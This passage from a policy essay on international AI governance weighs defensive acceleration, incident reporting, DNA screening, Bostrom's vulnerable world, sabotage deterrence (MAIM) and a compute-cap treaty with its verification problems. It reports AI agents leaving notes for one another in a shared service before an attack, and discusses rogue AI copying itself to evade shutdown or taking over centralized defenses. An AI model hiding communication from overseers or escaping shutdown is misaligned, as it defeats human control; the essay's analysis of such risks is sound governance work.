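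Carlsmith argues that developers should restrain capability work to make the sweet spot last longer, which is one argument for company pauses. Whether the extra time helps depends on what the AI labor produces. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies separately track how far they have automated safety research and capabilities research. If automation of capabilities research kept pulling ahead, that would suggest AI labor was shortening the sweet spot faster than it was improving safety.

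## If defense can keep pace, what must states still agree on?

If AI defenses keep pace with AI attacks, states can probably avoid some of the hardest agreements, such as a worldwide pause in AI development. They would still have to agree on who gets the defensive tools, who warns whom about flaws and incidents, which DNA orders companies check, and who may shut down an attacking AI system in another country. Only parts of these arrangements exist in late 2026, and most are voluntary, national or designed to deal with human criminals.

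### The case for defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out the idea of d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thinks technology has done enormous good and that delaying it is harmful, but that some technologies mostly help people protect themselves while others mostly help people attack. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or "differential", meaning that society speeds up protective technologies more than the rest.

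Buterin includes decentralization because he fears concentrated power as well as AI itself. Past rulers could not watch everyone, and their soldiers could refuse orders. AI could remove both limits by interpreting surveillance of a whole population and running robot armies. A political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, might then control a country permanently. Buterin asked followers on three platforms whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolized or delayed by ten years. Large majorities chose delay, regardless of who would hold the monopoly.

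The essay's model of a free society is Switzerland, where mountains helped a country with very dispersed power survive among stronger neighbors. Buterin wants technology to give other places the same protection. That means communications and supplies that keep working when international trade breaks down, buildings and medicine that stop epidemics early, computers that isolate programs from one another, and tools that help people recognize scams and falsehoods. Buterin's essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) adds AI that runs on a person's own device and is loyal to that person, so that nobody has to face a very persuasive AI alone.

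The best argument that such defenses reduce the need for hard agreements is that a country can install them by itself. If it cleans its indoor air or patches its software, it is safer even when its rivals do nothing, and it doesn't have to inspect anyone. A pause, by contrast, works only if everyone able to build the technology joins and nobody cheats. Buterin similarly argues that a more secure internet leaves governments with less reason to invade people's privacy or use "shady international diplomatic tactics" against each hacker.

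*My response to AI 2027* extends the argument to AI takeover. It criticizes a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that only the attacker in this scenario benefits from the new technology. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings. The defenses wouldn't have to be perfect, since an AI in a powerful position may not risk an attack that is likely to fail at least partly.

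This argument is persuasive only if the defenders stay close behind the leader and have time to build. Buterin accepts both conditions and still favors slowing down superintelligent AI. He cites the thinning of the ozone layer as one problem that people solved, and solving it also took an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol.

### The fallback on hardware

Critics told Buterin that the world might have only a few years before superintelligence, too little time to build these defenses. *d/acc* (2025) proposes two stopgaps. The first is legal liability for the people who use, deploy or develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. If liability proved too weak, Buterin would accept a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years.

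Under this plan, industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that stops it from running unless three international bodies sign an approval every week. At least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The approvals would not refer to particular machines, so the bodies could not keep one country's data centers running while stopping another's. Consumer devices would be exempt.

Since the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body could halt it. If each body has a 2% chance per year of withholding its signature by mistake or under pressure, the chance of an unwanted worldwide pause is about 6% a year. If two signatures were enough, that chance would fall to about 0.1%, but two bodies would have to withhold their signatures to stop a dangerous system.

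The plan is also not yet practical. A blogger who writes as David (in Somerville) and disclaims expertise judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that the technical tools for checking such limits are not ready. A treaty today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Buterin would keep the pause in reserve, but others, including Lifland (2026), want one much sooner. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown and therefore probably an agreement with China.

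### Tools for countries that lack them

Attackers can hijack poorly protected computers in one country and use them against another, and a disease outbreak can grow unnoticed wherever nobody is testing for it. Suppose a rich country would detect a new virus after 10 days and a poor one after 40. If infections double every five days, the outbreak in the poor country would be 64 times as large at detection as one in the rich country. By then it would probably have crossed borders, so helping the poor country test sooner also protects the rich one.

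An agreement could pay for defensive tools and require notice before anyone withdraws them. It need not give every government a frontier model, because countries can share software patches, vaccine designs and test results, which are much less useful to an attacker than the model that produced them. But a ministry with badly configured networks also needs its own staff or a provider it trusts to run a capable model on them.

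The Pandemic Agreement, which World Health Organization members adopted in May 2025, is a partial precedent for sharing access. It aims to make 20% of participating manufacturers' pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the organization as they are produced, but it left the details to further negotiation. Access to frontier AI still depends on company programs such as Project Glasswing and on the American government, whose order in June cut off even allies. Buterin also worries that national plans for sharing the wealth from AI would leave most people in other countries with no enforceable claim to it, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

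### Warnings about flaws and incidents

In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the breach for weeks before it told the Australian agency. A reporting agreement could shorten such delays by naming a 24-hour contact office in each country and setting a deadline for notifying foreign victims.

Near misses are worth reporting too. If OpenAI had told other developers in May that its agents were leaving notes for one another in a shared service, those developers could have checked their own systems for the same behavior two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

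Unfixed software flaws need more secrecy than incidents, because a report of a flaw shows readers how to attack. Suppose 30 governments learn of a flaw before the patch is ready, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it or using it. The chance that at least one does is 45%, compared with 6% if only three governments know. Under a sensible agreement, the people who can fix a flaw would therefore learn of it first, and everyone else would learn of it once a patch is ready.

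Existing rules, including China's, mostly send reports of flaws to a government's own authorities. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to report a flaw that attackers are using. UN members have endorsed responsible reporting of flaws as a voluntary norm and keep a directory of national contacts.

Britain is considering measures closer to what AI incidents require. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes pilots in which AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. It also announces work on how organizations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and on how to respond when AI agents cause an emergency that moves faster and spreads wider than the ones governments usually plan for. Ministers have yet to settle the details, and the measures are national rather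 than international.

Governments can also issue public warnings without a treaty, as American agencies did in December with their advice on post-quantum cryptography. But the advice did not name the weak algorithms, so foreign operators had to guess which of their systems were most at risk. A reporting agreement could let governments share those details confidentially with trusted technical teams in other countries.

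### The same DNA checks everywhere

If companies with 95% of the market for made-to-order DNA screen every order, they will stop fewer than 95% of attackers, because an attacker can look for a company in the other 5%, at home or abroad. A company also gains little by refusing a suspicious customer if its competitors never hear about the refusal and accept that customer's next order.

A common rule would remove the price advantage companies gain by skipping the checks. It would have to cover machines that laboratories use to make their own DNA, let companies tell each other which orders they have refused, and include surprise test orders, since a company can have good screening software and use it carelessly. Someone would also have to keep secret the most sensitive parts of the list of dangerous sequences.

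An agreement to screen DNA orders looks like one of the easier ones to reach. Screening costs little compared with a pandemic, and few governments gain from letting private buyers order pathogen DNA. The agreement would do little to stop a state weapons program that makes its own DNA.

Many large companies screen orders voluntarily through an industry consortium, and the International Organization for Standardization published a screening standard in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no inspection system and does not require companies to screen orders.

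### An attack from another country's machines

Suppose an AI system on rented servers in state A is breaking into hospital computer systems in state B. Nobody in A's government ordered the attack, and whoever rented the servers used a false name. B's defensive AI traces the intrusion to those servers within minutes.

Inside B, and with the hospitals' consent, the defender can block the traffic, disconnect infected machines and replace stolen passwords. It can also ask the hosting company in A to cut off the customer. If the company does not answer, B's defender is still not free to break in, because unauthorized access is a crime in most countries and A may also call it a violation of sovereignty. Governments disagree on the sovereignty question. France has said that intruding into its systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain does not accept that sovereignty alone prohibits such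 intrusions.

No exception in international law fits B's situation well. Self-defense requires an armed attack, which might include an intrusion that kills patients but probably not one that steals records. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a state uses to make another state stop breaking the law. B could use them only if A had broken the law, for example by failing in a duty to stop an attack it knew about. B could plead necessity only if breaking in were the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and would not seriously harm an essential interest of A's. Both a defensive AI and a human lawyer would have trouble establishing all of that in a few seconds.

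B would normally ask A for help. About 80 countries, not including Russia or China, have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires each member to keep a contact point open around the clock. The convention is meant to preserve evidence and prosecute people. It lets police in B read data stored in A if someone with authority over the data agrees, but it does not let them switch off the server. The UN General Assembly adopted a broader cybercrime convention in December 2024, which also provides for round-the-clock contacts and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Like the Budapest Convention, it leaves enforcement on A's territory to A.

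Delay matters more if the attacker is an AI system that can copy itself. Suppose it moves a copy to another host at a random moment, after 12 hours on average. Then

chance of stopping it before it copies itself = e^(−response time ÷ 12 hours)

| How A responds | Response time | Chance of stopping it first |
|---|---|---|
| Staff find an email after the weekend | 36 hours | 5% |
| Police contact gets a court order the same day | 6 hours | 61% |
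| A's own system acts under rules agreed in advance | 1 hour | 92% |

The times are invented, except that Australian staff really did take almost 36 hours to read OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

States could achieve the one-hour response by agreeing in advance on what evidence B must send. A's own system would suspend the servers and keep a copy for investigators. If B turned out to be wrong, A's system would restore service and B would cover the cost of the mistake. This is safer than letting B's defender enter, because the attacker may have hijacked the servers from an innocent company, and B's AI lacks information about what else depends on them. It also avoids giving any foreign AI permanent access to A's networks, which a rogue AI would have good reason to steal. Buterin's proposal to make owners liable for hijacked equipment would also help, since it would give the hosting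 company a financial reason to answer quickly.

Police have already removed a virus from computers in other countries without such an agreement. In 2019, French police took over a server in France that controlled the Retadup virus and used it to make the virus delete itself from more than 850,000 computers, mostly in Latin America. This worked because the virus received its commands from one place. Copies of an AI system that made their own decisions might have no such server.

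The agreement should cover break-ins and sabotage but not speech. *My techno-optimism* distinguishes cyber defense from information defense by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They can agree when someone breaks into a hospital's computers. If the agreement also covered "harmful information", governments could use it to silence critics abroad.

None of this helps much if A's government is behind the attack or protects the attacker. B then has to rely on domestic defenses, sanctions, and whatever countermeasures the law allows.

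### Can a good defense alarm a rival?

The Course Correct gives anti-ballistic missiles as an example of a defense that can be very destabilizing. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. The victim could still retaliate with 100, which should deter both from starting a war. Now suppose one of them builds 100 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. They would stop only 100 of the 1,000 warheads in a surprise attack, but all 100 in a retaliation. The interceptors are therefore most valuable to a country that strikes first, which gives the other country a reason to build more warheads or to attack before the interceptors are ready.

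The United States and the Soviet Union acted on this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a later protocol reduced that to one site. The United States withdrew in 2002.

An AI defense threatens a rival if it takes away the rival's ability to retaliate. AI that could track missile submarines, or make interceptors far more accurate, would recreate the problem that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty addressed. A browser patch poses no such threat, and the rival's own citizens receive the same update. Protecting all of a country's networks falls somewhere in between. If country A became nearly impossible to hack but could still hack country B, B would lose one way of answering an attack and might expect A to become bolder. Any nuclear weapons B had would still deter a major war.

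Unlike a missile interceptor, which cannot destroy a city, an AI model that finds software flaws for its owner to fix also finds flaws that an attacker could use. When A's government runs such a model on widely used software, B cannot tell whether A is reporting every flaw or keeping some to exploit later. Publishing fixes promptly would give B some reassurance, which is another reason for rivals to agree on how they report flaws.

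A partial defense can also push an attacker toward a larger goal. In an example from The Course Correct, an attacker needs three times the defender's resources to seize half of a small country, but only equal resources to seize all of it, because the population is too small to cover the whole territory. Strengthening the defense of half the country may therefore make seizing all of it more attractive. A state whose small intrusions keep failing could likewise save its best tools for one large strike.

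These risks are real, but a treaty like that of 1972 would be a poor answer to most of them. Satellites could verify that treaty by counting missile sites and their enormous radars, but they cannot count copies of a program. A limit on civilian network defense would also leave hospitals open to criminals. States would do better to share civilian defenses widely and limit only AI that threatens nuclear forces. The Course Correct criticizes "naive defensive acceleration" more broadly, arguing that its supporters put too much effort into inventing defenses and too little into alliances and institutions that investigate threats. The hospital case supports this criticism, since what B lacked was A's consent.

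### Who controls the defending systems?

A defender strong enough to protect many countries could also coerce them. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* warns that a powerful AI could take over centrally run defenses and use them to attack. Buterin would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than hunt down every potential attacker, which would require surveillance of everyone. The essay gives three conditions for defenses to work against a leading AI: local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their defenses at once, and it must not have persuaded people that they need no defense. If most governments bought their protection from one company, the first two conditions could fail together.

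Suppose one system protects 20 countries and has a 1% chance of failing badly each year. About once a century, all 20 countries lose their protection at once. If each country instead runs its own weaker system with a 5% chance of failing each year, one system fails in an average year, but all 20 almost never fail together, provided that they do not share flaws. Most countries would probably prefer separate systems against hackers. Separate systems are less attractive against a contagious virus, because one country's failure can harm the others.

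Buterin's most recent essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), applies the same concern to AI companies. It criticizes what Scott Alexander calls "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause together when AI becomes truly dangerous, make one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin argues that this is equivalent to an open bid for national dominance, since both depend on the people in front being the good guys. According to EconoTimes, he adds that if several laboratories tried it, each could see the others' decisions as a threat, which would lead to an arms race.

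Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *AI #197* that AI will make discoveries nobody prepared for, and that some could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. The encryption warning supports a lead of months, because defenders needed time before attackers could make the same discovery. It does not support a permanent lead, which would leave every other country dependent on the leader's goodwill. Giving access to a few defenders first, then widening it on a published schedule, would partly address both concerns.

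*Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists Buterin's alternatives as public access to models, distributed defenses, cryptographic checks, oversight across borders and splitting up a model's parameters. Simpler checks on the authority to shut down an attacking system would help a great deal. The host state would keep control of the shutdown switch, both governments would get a record of every request, outside reviewers would examine each shutdown, and the authority would expire unless both sides renewed it.

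Military systems are the hardest to bring under any of these checks. Buterin considers military-adjacent actors the main source of risk and insists that a hardware treaty must not exempt them. But even a state that lets its cloud companies suspend a server at a foreigner's request will almost certainly refuse to suspend its army's servers on the same terms.

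## If defense cannot keep pace, what would have to be controlled?

If an attack were cheap to launch, catastrophic and impossible to block, governments would have to keep people from getting the means to carry it out. How much control that takes depends mostly on whether those means are rare, like enriched uranium, or common, like ordinary computers.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose instead that anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery.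 Scientists could not keep the method secret for long, and no government could confiscate all the glass.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and the world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it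 is false.

| Type of vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful states gain from a destructive act | A nuclear first strike that would succeed | Global governance |
| 2b | Many people each gain from a small harm that adds up | Much worse global warming | Global governance and national regulation |
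| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution, if nobody else rushes ahead |

An AI system that let a small group make a pandemic virus would create a type 1 vulnerability. A race in which states knowingly risk losing control of AI is closer to type 2a. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a similar danger between the United States and China, where each could cut back on safety to win the race.

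Type 1 leads to the most drastic conclusions. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each tried once and a single success were catastrophic, keeping the chance of catastrophe at 1% would require police to miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

Persuading half of the would-be attackers to give up would help little, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. If that number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 1 and 10,000 (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), halving the number of attackers would prevent the devastation in about 7.5% of cases. Bostrom estimates a 5–10% reduction in risk.

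Bostrom therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would classify what each person is doing, and officers would review anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world GDP. An attacker could work from any country that refused to run an equally reliable system, so every state would need one. That is why this kind of vulnerability could also require strong global governance.

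The main objection, much of which Bostrom accepts, is that such power is itself dangerous. Total surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and if a bad ideology captured a world government, there would be no outside society to show that another system works better. A permanent dictatorship could be worse than a terrible pandemic, from which people might recover. Heavy surveillance could also create more attackers by radicalizing some people. Bostrom suggests that states might build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but this does little to remove the danger, because a later government could switch it on.

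The hypothesis also does not show that a black ball exists, so it has the same gap as the argument that losing one domain means losing everything. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits of such surveillance and governance outweigh their dangers.

Controlling AI does not yet require monitoring everyone, because the most capable systems depend on scarce, specialized chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), and a small number of factories make nearly all of the best ones.

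### Keeping weights, chips and know-how from spreading

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should let a technology spread widely if it favors defense, and limit it if it favors attack and could cause a catastrophe. It treats restrictions as debatable when a technology favors attack but the damage stays local. The paper puts AI for biology and for attacks on critical infrastructure in the restricted group, but accepts that software with frequent updates, such as Chrome, is more resilient. The evidence from software and biology in 2026 broadly fits this division.

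One proposal for chips is a license that records every sale and resale. Inspectors would check that the chips are at their licensed locations. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, and shut down if someone moved it to the wrong country. For model weights (the trained parameters) and research secrets, AI companies would need much better protection against hackers and disloyal staff. For models that the public can use, companies would have to block dangerous requests.

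Chip controls are limited because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett points out that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and once they have been copied, nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. A terrorist group is unlikely to train a frontier model but could easily download one, so guarding weights does more to prevent misuse than guarding chips.

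Chip controls are also hard to enforce. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on governments being able to tell who is using a chip after its sale, but provide no way to find out. Toner's objection also applies, because governments have to watch more and more buyers as each capability gets cheaper. Nonproliferation is therefore better at delaying an attack than at preventing one, and it does nothing about the states and companies that already have the technology.

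### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate plan for those states. They expect no great power to let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the threat of sabotage would deter states from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

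Sabotage would start small and escalate. A state might begin by spying on a project, then secretly spoil its training runs or make its chips fail more often. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then to missile strikes, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The plan relies on data centers being easier to attack than to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nothing can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one takes three to five times as long to build. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses.

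Better defensive AI could make deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) more dangerous. If AI systems protected a company's network well, quiet cyber sabotage would fail, and missiles would be a worried rival's remaining option. MAIM also conflicts with nonproliferation, because weak security that lets a rival government watch a project also helps thieves steal its model weights. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* therefore lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies for people who favor MAIM.

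Detecting a rival's progress is the most serious practical problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much as hardware. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two rivals could disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win a war.

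False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is making a dash for superintelligence, and that spies detect 90% of real dashes but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. About 73% of their alarms would then be false, and each false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless project.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a race to superintelligence would create these fears with or without MAIM, and that agreed escalation steps and inspections would make them less dangerous. They also think vague red lines can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They are right that a race would create these fears anyway, but a policy that normalizes sabotage also gives states more occasions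 to act on mistaken ones.

It is also unclear why the threat of sabotage would stop a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote RAND researchers who argue that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. *Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), questions whether sabotage could reliably prevent progress. The best-known precedent supports that doubt, since the Stuxnet worm wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges but did not end its enrichment program.

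Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would delay American AI development by at least six months:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The first number is the chance that China comes to expect that it would lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. The second is the chance that China then carries out serious sabotage, and the third is the chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. These are one analyst's judgments, but they show that the plan depends on several uncertain events. If the first two happen and the United States does not back down, the result could be a war between nuclear powers.

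*Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects even a successful standoff to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would make dangerous projects smaller and easier to hide. It also argues that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of escalation.

### A treaty to halt or cap development

A treaty would replace secret sabotage with limits that both sides can check. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI has since written a much more detailed draft.

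In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations used, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
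| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than some that companies had already completed, such as DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

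The draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. It would last until researchers can align superintelligence reliably, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

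Scher and colleagues think it "overwhelmingly likely" that advanced AI will produce at least one catastrophic technology that defenders can't stop. Having many candidate technologies makes this more plausible. If there were 20 and each independently had a 10% chance of being unstoppable, the chance of at least one would be 88%. But the chances probably aren't independent, because a general advance in defense could stop several of these technologies.

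The treaty's main justification does not depend on that estimate. MIRI expects that developers will not know how to align superintelligence before they build it. Defenders would then have no superintelligence they could trust to use against a rogue one, however well defense works in software or biology today. People who expect alignment to be easier have less reason to accept decades of restrictions.

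Hendrycks and colleagues raise the best objection, that armed forces want the very capabilities a moratorium would ban, so each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. The history of biological weapons supports this objection for treaties without inspections. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none, and then ran a huge secret weapons program. MIRI's draft agreement includes inspections, so whether it works would depend on how well compliance can be verified.

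Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft treaty would also increase state power by bringing AI chips under central control and tracking researchers. They reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This reply holds only if someone would otherwise build superintelligence soon and manage to control it. The treaty would still be far less intrusive than Bostrom's Panopticon, because it would track thousands or tens of thousands of researchers instead of everyone.

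Even under a treaty, coalition members could sabotage a project if sanctions failed, with much the same risk of war as under MAIM. But they would first have inspectors' evidence and a rule that the other side had accepted or at least knew about. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to inspections, because states that fear sabotage have a reason to prove that their projects are harmless.

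### What inspectors would have to see

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), verification requires inspectors to confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is and that there is no large amount of undeclared computing elsewhere.

| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | What is possible in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Factory and sales records, counts on site | Easier for new chips than for those already sold |
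| Whether a data center is hidden | Electricity use, heat images, intelligence | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
| Whether chips are training a model | Cloud records, network taps, power sensors, counters on the chip | Cloud records work now; secure counters do not exist |
| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Plausible while few people have the skills |

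Large clusters are easier to detect by their power use than small ones. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Sixteen chips need about 22 kilowatts, about as much as three home electric-car chargers. Electricity use alone also doesn't show whether a cluster is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, and Ansari found no published measurement of how often monitoring it would raise false alarms.

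Software can recognize AI training from a data center's power and network activity with 95% accuracy, but only where the owner cooperates. Researchers have not systematically tested it against someone who disguises a training run. Counters built into chips would be much harder to fool, if engineers could protect them from tampering. The H100 chip already counts its own operations, but its designers intended the counters for finding faults, and owners can access them through the chip's built-in software.

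Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. Secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use, so if work started now, they would reach that point between 2032 and the end of 2034.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic. It concludes that verification is likely feasible for many agreements, even if states need it very soon, given strong political will and some help from the countries being monitored. The two assessments are compatible because inspectors can do by hand some of the checks that chips can't yet do. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors constant physical access to the chips. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states switch off their chips and let rivals' inspectors confirm it. In 2026, states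 could therefore verify a crude halt more easily than a limit that let most AI work continue, but under a halt they would lose the use of their existing AI.

Ansari argues that hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, and compares this to nuclear inspections. The comparison holds only if inspectors have time to act on the evidence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with working data centers might break the rules and build superintelligence quickly. If states destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator could need a decade or more to do this, but almost nobody would agree to that destruction.

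### How cheaper training weakens a cap

A limit on computing power works only while dangerous models need a lot of it. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is *g*, then

computing needed after t years = computing needed today ÷ g^t

Suppose the first catastrophically dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and that hardware does not improve. The table shows how long it would be before someone could train an equivalent model in one year on 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, or on a single gaming computer that does 10^14 useful operations per second.

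| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 16 H100s | One gaming computer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.8 years | 9.4 years |
| 10 times | 2.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |

Lowering the cap each year would help for a while, but inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as hardware. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed to about a seventh.

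Developers may also be able to spread one training run over many small sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes methods that need little enough communication to work over ordinary internet connections. A lot of hardware can exist outside data centers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, combined 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, though the same volunteers could not simply have trained a frontier model, because AI training is a different kind of work. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled state might evade both.

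Restrictions on researchers will be harder to enforce as AI does more of the research. A government can interview a few thousand scientists, but it has no similar way to check on copies of a model that run in secret. Any treaty that relies on skilled researchers being few therefore has to take effect before AI can replace them.

Waiting also does more harm in some areas than in others. Barnett judges that states could reverse a refusal to accept inspections, but could almost never reverse an algorithmic advance or the release of a dangerous model. Even governments that do not want a cap now therefore have good reason to preserve the option, and some may prefer limits that start only when agreed warning signs appear.

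### Frontier systems or ordinary computers

If only frontier systems are dangerous, limits on a few states and companies could be enough. The United States and China could watch the largest data centers and the few factories that supply them, and other countries would need much lighter controls. The nuclear comparison works best in this case, because inspectors can count a scarce material.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once people can train or run a dangerous model on ordinary hardware. Unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability shrinks threefold every year, and people can download a finished model. Open models have been only months behind closed ones, so a cap would have to stop frontier development before it produced dangerous models. If developers openly released a catastrophically dangerous model, an agreement between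 Washington and Beijing to stop training new ones would leave every existing copy in use. Governments would have to monitor small clusters and perhaps home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

At that point, controlling what AI can do in the physical world may be more practical than controlling AI itself. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biology laboratories. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, instead of letting people buy their own machines. Someone with a dangerous model on a laptop would still need materials to make a virus. These controls are much narrower than the Panopticon, and they would work whether the virus design came from an AI system or a person. They would do nothing against an attack carried out entirely in software.

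## How much should be built before the answer is known?

Governments will probably have to decide how much to build before anyone knows whether defensive AI can keep pace. International institutions take years to set up. States approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, eleven years after the first atomic bombs exploded, and the treaty that expanded its role came in 1968. Governments may have less time with AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

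### When early building pays

Suppose governments can build international controls on AI now, or wait to see whether defense fails. Building early pays if

p × q × r × D > C

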